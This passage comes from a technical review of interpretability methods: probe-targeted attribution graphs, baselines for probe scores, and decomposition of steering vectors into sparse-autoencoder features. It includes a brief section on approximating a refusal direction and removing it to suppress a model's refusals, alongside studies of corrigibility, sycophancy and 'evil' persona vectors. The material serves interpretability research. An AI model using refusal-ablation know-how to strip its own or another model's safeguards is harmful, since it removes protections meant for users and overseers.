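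For each probe, they chose the "belief point", the layer at which the average score of the positive texts rises most steeply, and required accuracy there to be within a few percentage points of its peak. They didn't rely on accuracy alone because the residual stream keeps information long after the model has computed it, so a probe can still be accurate many layers after that. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and Llama 3.2 1B has 16.

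| Concept | Texts compared | Gemma: layer, accuracy | Llama: layer, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Toxic sentences and detoxified versions | 22, 90.0% | 14, 90.9% |
| Sentiment | Positive and negative film reviews | 21, 80.1% | 15, 63.0% |
| Reasoning | Questions that need several facts and questions that need one | 15, 87.6% | 9, 76.5% |
| Truthfulness | True and false statements, including ones about cities and translations | 14, 88.2% | 1, 55.2% |

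Palit and colleagues measured accuracy using the difference in means corrected for within-class covariance, which turns a pattern into a filter, but they traced the uncorrected difference. The toxicity graph therefore explains the score of a direction that may be less than 90% accurate.

The researchers applied Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation to the four concept directions, which subtracts from each vector its components along the previous ones. The paper also reports that the resulting directions are nearly orthogonal, with no cosine above 0.069, and treats this as a property of the model, but the procedure would make them orthogonal whatever the model is like. The cosines before this step would show whether the model itself represents the concepts in nearly orthogonal directions.

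#### Removing features from the two graphs

The main experiment compares a graph for the probe score (the probe graph) with a graph for the next token (the logit graph) on the same prompt. Palit and colleagues sorted the features in the two pruned graphs into those only in the probe graph, those only in the logit graph, and those in both. They removed each set in turn on 50 prompts per concept, and measured the probe score and how often the most likely next token changed. The table gives the results for Gemma, with the share of changed tokens in brackets.

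| Concept | Score before | Probe-only features removed | Logit-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

Removing about 190 probe-only features cut the toxicity score by 60% without changing any next token, while removing about 347 logit-only features changed every next token but barely affected the score. The separation was less clear for truthfulness, where removing the probe-only features changed a quarter of the tokens. Palit and colleagues conclude that a model represents a concept and produces its output through separate mechanisms.

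The experiment shows that the graphs can pick out features that affect a probe score, and that removing those features has the predicted effect in the running model. A graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it could easily have been wrong about what happens when features are removed. But the experiment isn't good evidence for separate mechanisms, for three reasons.

Some of the logit-only features may be unable to affect the probe. The truthfulness probe reads at layer 14, but an ordinary logit graph includes features from all 26 layers. Features from the later layers would automatically count as logit-only, and removing them would leave the probe's score unchanged even if the model used the same mechanism for both tasks. Palit and colleagues write that they extract both graphs at the belief point, which might mean they left out later features, but they don't say which layers the logit-only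 features come from. Some must come from before the probe, since removing the set changes the scores slightly. Repeating the test with only those earlier features would show whether the effect is still small when every removed feature can influence the probe.

Much of the result also follows from how the sets were chosen. A feature is probe-only if it has enough influence on the probe to survive pruning but too little on the logit, so removing such features ought to change the score more than the token. The reverse holds for logit-only features, which were kept because they help to produce the predicted token. The two outcomes also differ in sensitivity, since the score can change by any amount but the most likely token stays the same until another overtakes it. The change in the token's probability would be a fairer measure, and removing the same number of randomly chosen active features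 would show how much disruption to expect from removing any set of that size.

The probe and logit graphs share many features. For toxicity, Palit and colleagues count about 190 features that appear only in the probe graph and 166 that appear in both, so 47% of the features in the probe graph are also in the logit graph. The figure is 46% for sentiment, 53% for truthfulness and 60% for reasoning. Palit and colleagues nevertheless describe the features behind the probe score and those behind the output as "largely non-overlapping". For every concept except sentiment, removing the shared features also changed the probe score more than removing the probe-only features did.

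The results for Llama are more mixed than the summary suggests. Removing the logit-only features again changed every token but barely affected most scores. Removing the probe-only features lowered the toxicity score from 0.43 to −0.10, but removing the shared features raised it to 0.67. Removing the probe-only features also moved the sentiment score from −0.47 to 2.40. Palit and colleagues call this a reduction in magnitude, although 2.40 is about five times as far from zero. The truthfulness probe was only 55% accurate, so there was little to explain.

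#### Predicting a probe's accuracy from its graph

Palit and colleagues also tested whether a probe's graphs can predict its accuracy. They built graphs for 100 prompts at every layer for every concept, and described each graph with 35 statistics, such as its density, its largest edge and how unequally influence is spread over its nodes. They averaged these statistics over prompts and trained a model to predict the probe's accuracy at that layer from the averages. On held-out combinations of concept and layer in Gemma, the predicted and actual accuracies had a rank correlation of 0.91, and the predictions explained 84% of the variance. Using each layer's average accuracy across concepts as the prediction gave a correlation of 0.08.

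In the toxicity graphs, influence was more concentrated, features were more active and edges were stronger at the accurate layers. The pattern was weak for truthfulness, where only graph density differed significantly.

Layer depth could account for part of the 0.91 correlation, which makes it weaker evidence that the graph's shape reflects the quality of the probe. The layer baseline's correlation of 0.08 is misleadingly low because concepts differ in their average accuracy. Once Palit and colleagues subtracted each concept's average, the layer baseline reached 0.59 and the graph statistics reached 0.93. The held-out data were also very similar to the training data. From the middle layers on, the graphs for neighbouring layers on a representative prompt had an overlap of about 0.9 (shared features divided by all features in either graph). If layer 14 is held out and layers 13 and 15 are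 in the training set, the model can interpolate between them.

Holding out a whole concept avoids that problem. In Gemma, the correlations were still 0.93 to 0.95 for sentiment and reasoning, which is the best evidence that the statistics carry over to new concepts. In Llama, however, the correlations ranged from −0.74 to 0.48. It would help to compare these results with predictions from depth alone on each held-out concept, since a probe's accuracy and the size of its graph can both grow with depth.

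Palit and colleagues suggest using the shape of the graph to indicate how well a model represents a concept. They call this indicator "probe-free", which can't be quite right, since the graph needs a probe direction as its target, and finding one took 10,000 labelled texts for each concept.

#### What the individual features explain

Palit and colleagues also tested whether the features in a prompt's graph predict how far the probe score lies from the classification threshold. They recorded whether each of 100 features was present and fitted a linear regression across 100 prompts. The regression worked well for toxicity, with a rank correlation above 0.66 at every layer and a peak of 0.86 at layer 10. Two features in layer 0 accounted for most of the prediction. One responds to insults about mental capacity and the other to expletives and slurs, so the toxicity probe seems to depend heavily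 on vocabulary.

For sentiment, the features explained 23% of the variance at layer 10 and only 8% at layer 21, the layer chosen for the graphs. For reasoning, the most they explained was 14%. Palit and colleagues think sentiment depends on metaphor, hedging and negation across a whole sentence, which a list of features can't capture.

Simpler explanations for the poor fit need to be ruled out first. The regression used only whether each feature was present, not how active it was, even though an edge's weight is proportional to the feature's activation. It also left out error nodes, which might supply much of the sentiment score. On each prompt the edges still add up to the score, so the poor fit doesn't show that the graph is wrong. Running the regression on the edge weights, with the error nodes included, would show which kind of information was missing.

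The feature labels also need care. The layer-0 feature for expletives and slurs also appears in 87 of 100 film reviews, where Palit and colleagues label it a marker of film-review style. Both labels can hardly be right unless the feature responds to something broader than either. They describe another feature, number 14198 in layer 9, as a "truth detector" for news-style factual claims, but according to the caption for its activating examples, it specialises in city tokens. They describe a third as a "truth anchor" for proper names and academic institutions, but according to the same caption, it responds to French names and French text.

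Many of the statements used for truthfulness are about cities, so features for place names will appear in the graphs whether or not the statements are true. A feature that responds equally to "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" and "The capital of Japan is Osaka" can have a large edge to the truth score and still be useless for telling the two statements apart.

The features that best predicted the score appeared in 6 to 21 times as many graphs as a random feature, which Palit and colleagues take as evidence of a common core. But choosing features for their predictive power already favours common ones, because a feature that rarely appears can't predict much across 100 prompts. Comparing the predictive features with equally common ones that don't predict the score would be more informative.

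Palit and colleagues don't report the error-node share, so readers can't tell how much of the toxicity score of 102.5 came from features. The dictionary was probably the smaller of the two cross-layer transcoders that the circuit-tracer library offers for Gemma 2 2B, which have 426,000 and 2.5 million features. Every feature number in the paper is below 16,384, the number of features per layer in the smaller version.

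The removal experiments can't supply the missing share. Removing the probe-only features lowered the toxicity score by 61 and removing the shared ones lowered it by 66, and these reductions add up to more than the whole score. Some features in one set probably feed features in the other, so the two reductions count part of the same signal twice. Negative contributions from elsewhere may also offset part of the total.

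### Directions as targets in circuit-tracer

The circuit-tracer library of Hanna and colleagues handles most of this. It computes and displays the graphs, and lets users change feature activations to test what they find. Its Python interface accepts the model's most likely tokens, tokens that the user names, or custom directions as targets. The command line only has settings for logits.

The documentation from Hanna and colleagues doesn't specify the layer at which a custom direction attaches, which matters a great deal for a concept direction. Suppose a probe with direction $w$ was trained at layer 14 of Gemma, but the software attaches $w$ at the end of the model, as it would a logit's direction. The graph then explains the dot product of $w$ with the final residual stream, which includes the outputs of the later layers. That number can be very different from the probe score, and the final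 normalisation may also rescale it.

The underlying method works at any layer, because the backward pass that finds a feature's edges can also start from a probe's weight vector. Palit and colleagues used the library to build graphs for probes at every layer. Their graphs for the Llama truthfulness probe at layer 1 contained only about 23 features, while those for most later probes contained several hundred. This suggests they did attach the direction at the chosen layer, because a direction attached at the end of the model could receive edges from features in all 16 layers.

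Anyone using a custom direction can check this in two ways. First, the edges into the target, plus any bias contribution, should add up to $w^\top x$ measured directly at the probe's layer. Second, no feature from a later layer should have an edge into the target.

### Why a raw score needs a baseline

Even a correctly attached direction can give a misleading graph, because part of a raw probe score is the same on every prompt. Let $m$ be the midpoint between the two class means, and let $w$ be the difference in means scaled to length 1. The average scores of the two classes are

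$$w^\top \mu_1 = w^\top m + \tfrac{1}{2}\|\Delta\mu\|, \qquad w^\top \mu_0 = w^\top m - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\Delta\mu\|$$

Only the second term on each side depends on the concept. The common part, $w^\top m$, can be much larger and can have either sign.

The reasoning probe in Gemma is a likely example. Its score was negative on every test prompt, averaging −21.4. Palit and colleagues conclude that the probe was detecting the absence of reasoning. But if the common part were −25 and the class means were 8 apart, prompts that need reasoning would average −21 and the others −29. A score of −21.4 would then clearly indicate reasoning. We can't infer the class from the sign of a raw score without knowing the common part.

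Activations often share a large component. When Marks and colleagues built vectors for 20 keywords such as "nurse", "surgery" and "tenure", the vectors all pointed in nearly the same direction until the researchers subtracted the average vector.

The same problem can affect the choice of layer. The belief point is where the average score of the positive texts rises fastest, but that average includes the common part. If the scores of both classes rise together, the layer looks important even though the probe separates them no better than before. The gap between the class averages would be a safer guide.

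Subtracting $w^\top m$ from the target corrects the number but not the graph. A constant has no inputs, so it only changes the bias term, and every edge stays as it was. The subtraction has to happen edge by edge. Let $A_s(x)$ be the total edge weight from source $s$ to the probe on prompt $x$, added up over token positions, and let $\langle A_s \rangle$ be its average over a set of reference prompts. With embeddings, errors and biases among the sources,

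$$w^\top x - \langle w^\top x \rangle = \sum_s \big(A_s(x) - \langle A_s \rangle\big)$$

The differences show which sources make this prompt's score unusual. Suppose a toxic sentence scores 100 and the reference sentences average 85:

| Source | Edge on the toxic sentence | Average edge on reference sentences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| Feature 2 | 14 | 1 | 13 |
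| Everything else | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 15 |

Feature 2 accounts for 13 of the 15 points that set the toxic sentence apart, but feature 1 looks like the main toxicity feature in the raw graph because it contributes 60% of the score. Feature 1 is nearly as strong on harmless text. Removing it would still lower the score from 100 to 40, about as large a drop as Palit and colleagues found for toxicity. Measuring how far each removal lowers the scores of non-toxic sentences would show how much of the reported drop is specific to toxicity.

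Logit graphs already include a correction of this kind. Ameisen and colleagues subtract the average unembedding vector from the target, which removes whatever raises every token's score equally. A probe has no set of alternative outputs to average over, so the comparison has to be with other prompts.

SHIFT largely avoided the problem because its target was a classifier's loss, averaged over biographies from both classes. For a classifier with score $z$, correct label $y$ (0 or 1) and predicted probability $\sigma(z)$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score is $\sigma(z) - y$. If a feature adds the same amount $c$ to the score of every biography, removing it changes the average loss, to first order, by $-c$ times the average of $\sigma(z) - y$. That average is zero once the classifier's bias term has converged, so the feature gets almost no credit. This cancellation doesn't happen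 in a graph for one prompt, because there is no second class.

Where paired prompts exist, they are the most natural baseline. For their experiments on grammar, Marks and colleagues used pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and multiplied each gradient by the difference in activation between the two, so a feature equally active on both gets an attribution of zero. The toxicity data that Palit and colleagues used come in pairs of toxic and detoxified sentences, and a true statement about a capital can be paired with a false one. The choice of pair determines what the graph explains. Comparing a toxic sentence with its polite paraphrase isolates the wording, while comparing it with an unrelated sentence also includes differences in topic.

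An option that takes less computation is to remove from $w$ its component along the average activation, which makes the average score zero. But individual edges can still have large parts that are the same on every prompt. If one feature adds 50 to the score on every prompt and another subtracts 50, their contributions cancel, but their edges remain the two largest in the graph.

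## Replacing the direction with a few dictionary features

A graph with the probe score as its target accounts for the whole score, but it can be hard to read. The toxicity graphs of Palit and colleagues had about 350 features, and every new prompt requires a new graph. Decomposing the direction into dictionary features first could be much simpler. If a sentiment probe consisted mainly of a feature for praise and a feature for exclamation marks, researchers would know before running any prompts that it responds to punctuation as well as praise.

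The best argument for this approach is that a short list of features describes the direction itself, whereas a graph describes one score on one prompt. The features usually come with labels and example texts. Researchers can add them to the model's activations one at a time and make each one the target of its own graph. But many different lists can describe the same direction, and the easiest ways of making a list often pick the wrong features.

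### Combining the features' graphs

Suppose the list approximates the direction as $\hat{w} = \sum_i c_i d_i$, where the $d_i$ are decoder vectors. Edges are linear in the target's vector, so the edge from a source $s$ into $\hat{w}$ is a weighted sum of its edges into the listed vectors:

$$A_{s \to \hat{w}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i\, A_{s \to d_i}$$

To combine the graphs, one multiplies every edge into $d_i$ by $c_i$ and adds the edges from the same source. If a word embedding contributes 3 to $d_1$ and 1 to $d_2$, and the coefficients are 0.64 and $-0.48$, its combined edge is $0.64 \times 3 - 0.48 \times 1 = 1.44$. Pruning should come after the addition, because edges that look important in the separate graphs can cancel.

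The combined edges are the same as if $\hat{w}$ had been a custom target from the start, so they contain no new information. The list lets readers group the edges under labels, but the graph loses the residual's part of the score.

The formula also reads from the residual stream with decoder vectors, whereas an SAE reads with its encoder vectors. Encoder vectors are therefore the better choice for approximating a probe, in line with *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which treats an SAE as a set of linear probes trained without labels. If $u_i$ is the encoder vector of feature $i$ and $b_i$ its bias, then

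$$w \approx \sum_{i} c_i\, u_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad w^\top x \approx \sum_{i} c_i\,(z_i - b_i), \qquad z_i = u_i^\top x + b_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the feature's value before its threshold, which is exactly what an attribution graph decomposes.

Decoder vectors are the natural choice for a steering vector, because adding $v \approx \sum_i c_i d_i$ to the residual stream has about the same effect as raising the activation of each listed feature by $c_i$. The vector's direct effect on a later feature is then the sum of each $c_i$ times the linear weight from feature $i$ to the later one, and the graph is traced forwards from the listed features instead of backwards.

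Some listed features may have no node in the graph, because an attribution graph contains only features that are active on the prompt. For example, a feature with a threshold of 2, a value of 1.5 before the threshold, no bias and a coefficient of 0.8 is inactive but still contributes 1.2 points to the approximated probe score. Combining only the existing nodes omits this contribution. Attaching the feature's encoder vector by hand as a custom target fixes this, since the edge formula works whether or not the target is active. Steering can also activate features that were inactive on the original prompt, so the graph should come from the steered run.

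The same remedy helps when the list and the graph come from different dictionaries. Most published decompositions use SAEs trained on the residual stream, but the nodes of a typical attribution graph are transcoder features.

### Finding the coefficients

Finding the best combination of $k$ features from a large dictionary is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Researchers use approximate methods instead.

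The simplest method is to rank all features by their cosine with the direction and keep the top few. This works badly when the dictionary contains near-duplicates. Suppose two features each have a cosine of 0.40 with the direction and 0.95 with each other. Both would rank near the top, but together they account for 16.4% of the direction's squared norm, compared with 16% for either one alone.

Matching pursuit deals with duplicates by subtracting each feature before it looks for the next:

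1. Find the dictionary vector whose dot product with the remaining part of the direction is largest in absolute value.
2. Use the dot product, including its sign, as the coefficient.
3. Subtract the scaled vector and repeat with what is left.

*Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes an SAE that scores every feature against the same vector, and compares this to taking only the first step of non-negative matching pursuit. Ranking features by cosine similarity has the same limitation, because it never subtracts a chosen feature's contribution from the vector before scoring the others.

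In the earlier three-dimensional example, the direction was $w = (0.64, -0.48, 0.60)$ and the dictionary contained $d_1 = (1,0,0)$ and $d_2 = (0,1,0)$. If we add a third vector, $d_3 = (0.6, -0.8, 0)$, matching pursuit picks it first because its dot product with $w$ is 0.768, the largest of the three.

| Step | Vector chosen | Coefficient | Approximation so far | Share of the direction covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
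| 1 | $d_3$ | 0.768 | $(0.461, -0.614, 0)$ | 59% |
| 2 | $d_1$ | 0.179 | $(0.640, -0.614, 0)$ | 62% |
| 3 | $d_2$ | 0.134 | $(0.640, -0.480, 0)$ | 64% |

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) restates the known guarantees of matching pursuit. After each step, the remainder is orthogonal to the vector just chosen, the error never grows, and in the limit the approximation reaches the closest point the dictionary can represent. But the algorithm never revises an earlier coefficient. After step 2, the remainder is no longer orthogonal to $d_3$, so the coefficient of 0.768 is too large.

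Orthogonal matching pursuit corrects this by refitting all the chosen coefficients after every step. This keeps the remainder orthogonal to every vector chosen so far, as *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) explains. In the example, refitting after step 2 would change the coefficients to 0.60 for $d_3$ and 0.28 for $d_1$, and reach 64% with two features instead of three.

The exact refit is slow on the processors that run language models. Smith, in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024), a collection of research notes from Google DeepMind, therefore recommends gradient pursuit, which replaces the refit with a single gradient step. Let $r$ be the current remainder and $S$ the set of chosen features, including the newest. The update is

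$$g_i = d_i^\top r \ \ (i \in S), \qquad q = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, d_i, \qquad \eta = \frac{q^\top r}{q^\top q}, \qquad c_i \leftarrow \max(0,\; c_i + \eta\, g_i)$$

The numbers $g_i$ show how each coefficient should change to reduce the error, and $\eta$ is the step size that reduces it most. The maximum keeps every coefficient at zero or above, as in an SAE. In this non-negative version, the algorithm also looks for the largest positive dot product instead of the largest absolute value. (Anyone copying Smith's code for ordinary matching pursuit should restore the sign of the dot product. The code uses the absolute value as the coefficient, which increases the error whenever the best match is negative.)

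Smith calls this family of methods "inference-time optimisation" because it keeps a trained SAE's decoder but computes new coefficients for each vector. The tests used ordinary activations, not concept directions. In a one-layer model, gradient pursuit preserved more of the model's performance than the SAE encoder did with the same number of active features, but it did very poorly with a random dictionary. The best dictionary came from an SAE with about 99 active features per activation, even when gradient pursuit was allowed far fewer.

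Smith also compared the activations that the two methods assigned to one feature. The activations agreed closely when the feature was strongly active but were barely correlated when it was weakly active. A feature with a small coefficient may therefore be on the list only because of the algorithm used.

### Why the encoder fails on steering vectors

Running the steering vector through the SAE encoder produces a short list of features, but the list is misleading. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed why in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, using a steering vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it. They computed the vector at layer 14 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B as the average difference in activation between multiple-choice answers that accept such changes and answers that don't.

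They encoded this vector with an SAE of 16,384 features, and then encoded a vector of zeros. These were the five most active features in each case:

| Feature | Activation for the corrigibility vector | Activation for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | not in the top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |
| 15471 | not in the top five | 11.84 |

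A zero vector contains nothing to decompose, so its features come entirely from the encoder's bias. Most of the corrigibility vector's top features also come from this bias and have nothing to do with corrigibility. Mayne and colleagues got the same result for sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and three other behaviours, with features 4888 and 15603 ranking first and second every time.

The bias dominates because steering vectors are much shorter than the activations on which the SAE was trained. Multiplying the vector by 10 doesn't solve the problem, because the vector also lacks a component that the bias normally cancels. Activations on ordinary text have a large component that hardly changes from prompt to prompt, and in the direction of feature 4888 this component is strongly negative. The encoder has learned a bias of 86.2 for that feature, which cancels the component and keeps the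 feature near zero on most text. A steering vector is a difference between two averages, so the subtraction removes this component and leaves nothing for the bias to cancel.

This fault can also affect probe weights, since they are not activations either. Cosine ranking and the pursuit algorithms avoid it because they don't use the encoder's bias.

### Anger, weddings and task vectors

Early tests gave mixed results. Conmy and Nanda, writing in the same collection as Smith, used GPT-2 XL and residual-stream SAEs with 131,072 features, most of which never activated. They judged a steering vector by how often the model's continuations contained words on the intended subject and how much the vector worsened predictions on ordinary text.

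Conmy and Nanda's anger vector was the difference between the activations for "Anger" and "Calm" before layer 20. When they encoded the activation for "Anger", the most active feature clearly responded to anger and made up 16% of the total feature activation. Adding this one feature to prompts that began "I think you're" produced more angry continuations than adding the full vector, for the same harm to other predictions. This shows that a single feature can be a cleaner steering vector than a difference in activations. However, they encoded the activation for "Anger" and not its difference from "Calm", so they didn't decompose the direction itself.

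The wedding vector, which came from the prompts "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly", was harder to replace. The SAE found two strong features for weddings, but also features for plurals, for words ending in "-ly" and for the spaces Conmy and Nanda had used to make the prompts equally long. A vector built from only the interpretable features steered much worse than the original. Removing two of the space features from the original vector improved it. A list of features can therefore help find contamination in a direction even when it isn't good enough to replace it.

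*Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning* (2024) reports tests on task vectors in Phi-3 Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. A task vector captures a task that a prompt demonstrates by example, such as "hot → cold, big → small". The researchers computed each vector by averaging the residual stream at the arrows over many such prompts. Adding the vector to the residual stream on a prompt without examples makes the model do the task.

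Replacing a task vector with its SAE reconstruction removed much of the vector's effect, and almost all of it for translation from English to Spanish. Gradient pursuit with 40 features didn't solve the problem. Some of the features it chose were relevant to the task, but in some cases the first 30 or so were features that are active on most text.

They got better results by training the coefficients on the task itself. They started from the encoder's coefficients $\theta$, added the vector $\sum_i \theta_i d_i$ to prompts without examples, and adjusted $\theta$ to minimise

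$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i |\theta_i|$$

The first term measures how badly the steered model predicts the correct answers, and the second removes features that don't help. This cut the list from about 100 features to between 8 and 15, and the new vector worked better than the original. Starting from random coefficients didn't work.

The improvement may come from finding a different vector that does the task better, since nothing in $\mathcal{L}$ rewards closeness to the original task vector. The researchers rate the method's faithfulness to the original vector as low. Fine-tuning works well for finding features that can cause a behaviour but poorly for finding out what a given direction contains. It also needs a behaviour to optimise, which a probe doesn't have.

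*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 23 tasks and several models, including Gemma 1 2B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Fine-tuning removed 50–80% of the active features while keeping the vectors' effect, and it almost always beat gradient pursuit at the same number of features.

They then investigated where the features came from, which makes this the best published example of decomposing a direction and tracing its parts. In Gemma 1 2B, the features in the task vectors were mostly active on the arrows (90% of their total activation), just before the model answered. Using a version of Marks and colleagues' circuit method, they found another group of features with almost all of their activation (97%) on the answers in the examples. These seem to detect which task the examples demonstrate. Removing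 a task's detecting feature at layer 11, with attention patterns held fixed, greatly reduced the activation of the matching feature at layer 12. The link was weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning verbs into their "-ing" form.

The result shows that a decomposition can lead to a real mechanism. But the mechanism applies to the features that fine-tuning selected, and the parts of the original task vectors that fine-tuning dropped remain unexplained.

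### Refusal, sycophancy and personas

Later in 2024, some of the same researchers had more success with gradient pursuit when they applied it to a refusal direction in Phi-3 Mini. They took the direction from the weights of a modified version of the model that no longer refuses harmful requests. Two features were enough to approximate it, one for refusals of obscene content and one for apologies. Removing the two-feature vector from the model's activations suppressed refusals better than removing the original direction, and the model did no worse on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

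However, the results got worse with more or fewer features, and the test used only 100 prompts. The original direction was also a rough estimate, so it may have been easy to improve on.

Decomposing a sycophancy vector gave less convincing features. Its three-feature approximation contained one feature for answers (including some wrong ones), one that may respond to repeated phrases, and one for text that follows a multiple-choice answer. The approximation also steered less effectively than the original vector. The researchers had built the vector from multiple-choice questions, so these features may reflect the question format more than sycophancy. In Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, they found no small set of features that reproduced the vector's effect.

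Persona vectors, which steer a model towards a character trait, are harder still to express in a few features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares three such vectors from Llama 3.1 8B with the 131,072 features of a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary trained on two models at once. The highest cosine similarity with any feature was 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination. The best of 131,072 random vectors would reach only about 0.08, so these matches are far better than chance, but no single feature covers more than 14% of any of the three directions.

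The ten dictionary features that best match the evil vector mostly have fitting labels, such as torture, manipulation and attempts to get around safety measures. Their squared cosines with the vector add up to 73%, so they would cover 73% of it if they were all perpendicular to each other. If every pair of features had a cosine of 0.2, they would cover only about 27%. Working out how much of a direction the features cover therefore requires the overlaps between them as well as their cosines with the direction.

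The list for hallucination is much less informative. Its top three features respond to formal or technical writing, corporate or legal language, and numbered lists. The fifth responds to satirical news with invented scenarios. These features might describe the style in which the model makes things up, but they don't explain why it does.

Even so, the features were good enough for steering. The researchers averaged the matching decoder vectors for the other model, Qwen3-8B, weighting each by its cosine. When they added the result to Qwen's activations, its answers contained flattery, malice and invented Nobel Prize winners, much like Llama's answers. The evidence is limited to sample answers, so it doesn't show how much of the effect remained.

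A feature can reproduce a direction's effect while covering almost none of it. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained a probe on Qwen3-1.7B to tell whether the model was about to refuse a question or give a wrong answer. Feature 2191 of a 32,768-feature SAE promotes "As", the usual first word of the model's refusals ("As of my knowledge cutoff..."). Its cosine with the probe direction was only 0.16, so it accounts for 2.6% of the direction's squared norm. The best of 32,768 random vectors would have a cosine of about 0.10.

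Kazei added the feature's decoder vector to the activations for 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, and all 30 answers now began like refusals. The probe direction needed about twice the strength to do nearly as well. The version of the probe used for steering had a cosine of 0.25 with the feature. With either vector, only about 30% of the answers were actual refusals. Forcing the model to start with "As", without adding either vector, produced refusals in 37% of cases.

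Both vectors work by changing the first word, so their similar effects are weak evidence that they contain the same components. A steering test can show that a list of features is sufficient for a behaviour, but it doesn't measure how much of the direction the list covers.

Feature labels can also be misleading. Another feature related to Kazei's probe promotes words like "Sorry" and was active on 97% of refusals, but adding it to the activations produced no apologies in 60 attempts.

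### Subtracting one feature or adding another

A more basic problem is that an SAE doesn't allow negative coefficients, and neither does the usual form of gradient pursuit. The difference between two activations should contain features that are stronger in the first and features that are stronger in the second, and those stronger in the second need negative coefficients.

Mayne and colleagues checked how often this happens. Of the features that were active on their corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative prompts, whose answers reject changes. This alone is weak evidence, since about half would be by chance even if none were related to corrigibility. Their other count is better evidence. For each of seven behaviours, they took the 100 features with the largest average difference between positive and negative prompts. Between 44 and 58 of these were more active on the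 negative prompts, so large negative coefficients are common.

Conmy and Nanda had seen a sign of this in their wedding vector. It improved drastically when they also subtracted the three to five strongest features active only on the prompt about not discussing weddings.

A missing negative coefficient can also put a wrong feature on the list. In the corrigibility data, feature 14004 was strongly active on the negative prompts but not on the positive ones, so the steering vector points away from it. The encoder gave feature 14004 an activation of zero. Feature 3517 was rarely active on either kind of prompt, but its cosine with feature 14004 is $-0.82$. A vector that points away from 14004 therefore points towards 3517, and the encoder reported 3517 as active. A reader of the list would conclude that the steering vector adds feature 3517, but the prompts suggest that it subtracts feature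 14004.

Allowing negative coefficients makes the correct answer possible but doesn't single it out. In the three-dimensional example, $d_2$ and $d_3$ have a cosine of $-0.8$, almost the same as the two features in Gemma. The same approximation can then be written in two ways:

$$0.64\, d_1 - 0.48\, d_2 = 0.28\, d_1 + 0.60\, d_3 = (0.64, -0.48, 0)$$

Both versions use two features and cover 64% of the direction, so neither sparsity nor coverage can decide between them. Matching pursuit found a third version that uses all three vectors. On the activation $(5, 1, 0.5)$, they all supply 2.72 points of the score but divide it differently:

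| Coefficients | From $d_1$ | From $d_2$ | From $d_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.64,\ -0.48,\ 0$ | 3.20 | $-0.48$ | 0 | 2.72 |
| $0.28,\ 0,\ 0.60$ | 1.40 | 0 | 1.32 | 2.72 |
| $0.179,\ 0.134,\ 0.768$ | 0.90 | 0.13 | 1.69 | 2.72 |

Even the sign of $d_2$ depends on the method. A researcher with the first list would build graphs for features 1 and 2 and look for whatever suppresses feature 2. With the second list, the researcher would build graphs for features 1 and 3 and look for whatever activates feature 3. All three lists add up to the same vector, so the combined edges are identical. The choice of list changes only the explanation, but the purpose of making a list is to get that explanation.

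Requiring positive coefficients would select the second list here, but that choice would only be a convention. Negative weights on features of the opposite class are reasonable in a probe. If the dictionary lacked $d_3$, the requirement would leave only $0.64\,d_1$, and coverage would fall from 64% to 41%.

Mayne and colleagues suggest that the correct interpretation of a steering vector may depend on the activation it is added to, in which case no single list of features would be correct for every prompt. If feature 14004 is already active, adding the corrigibility vector can reduce it. If feature 14004 is inactive, it can't be reduced, and the vector may activate feature 3517 instead. They propose encoding the positive and negative activations separately and subtracting the results, which allows negative coefficients and uses the encoder only on real activations.

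For existing directions, a practical check is whether different methods select the same features. For the refusal direction in Phi-3, gradient pursuit, FISTA (an algorithm that penalises large coefficients) and a comparison of average feature activations on harmful and harmless prompts all selected the same two features. The methods agreed less on Kazei's refusal probe. Kazei ranked the features by encoding the direction at the length of a typical activation, by how closely their decoder vectors aligned with it, and by how much more active they were on refusals than on wrong answers. Only feature 2191 was in the top eight of all three rankings.

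## Building the direction and the dictionary to fit each other

A concept direction and an SAE's dictionary can fit badly because researchers usually train the SAE on varied text before choosing a concept to study, and they compute the direction without using the SAE. They can change either one to improve the fit. Galeone and colleagues found that very different directions can separate the same two classes. If another direction detects the concept about as well and is a sum of known features, it may be the better one to use. Alternatively, researchers can keep the texts that define the direction and train a new dictionary on them.

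### Subtracting the codes of two sets of prompts

The simplest way to fit a direction to an existing SAE is the one Mayne and colleagues proposed, which is to encode real activations first and subtract afterwards. The encoder turns each activation into a code, the list of its feature activations. Let $\bar a_i^+$ be the average activation of feature $i$ on the positive texts and $\bar a_i^-$ its average on the negative ones. The differences between these averages become the coefficients of the decoder vectors:

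$$\Delta\mu = \sum_i (\bar a_i^+ - \bar a_i^-)\, d_i + (\bar e^+ - \bar e^-)$$

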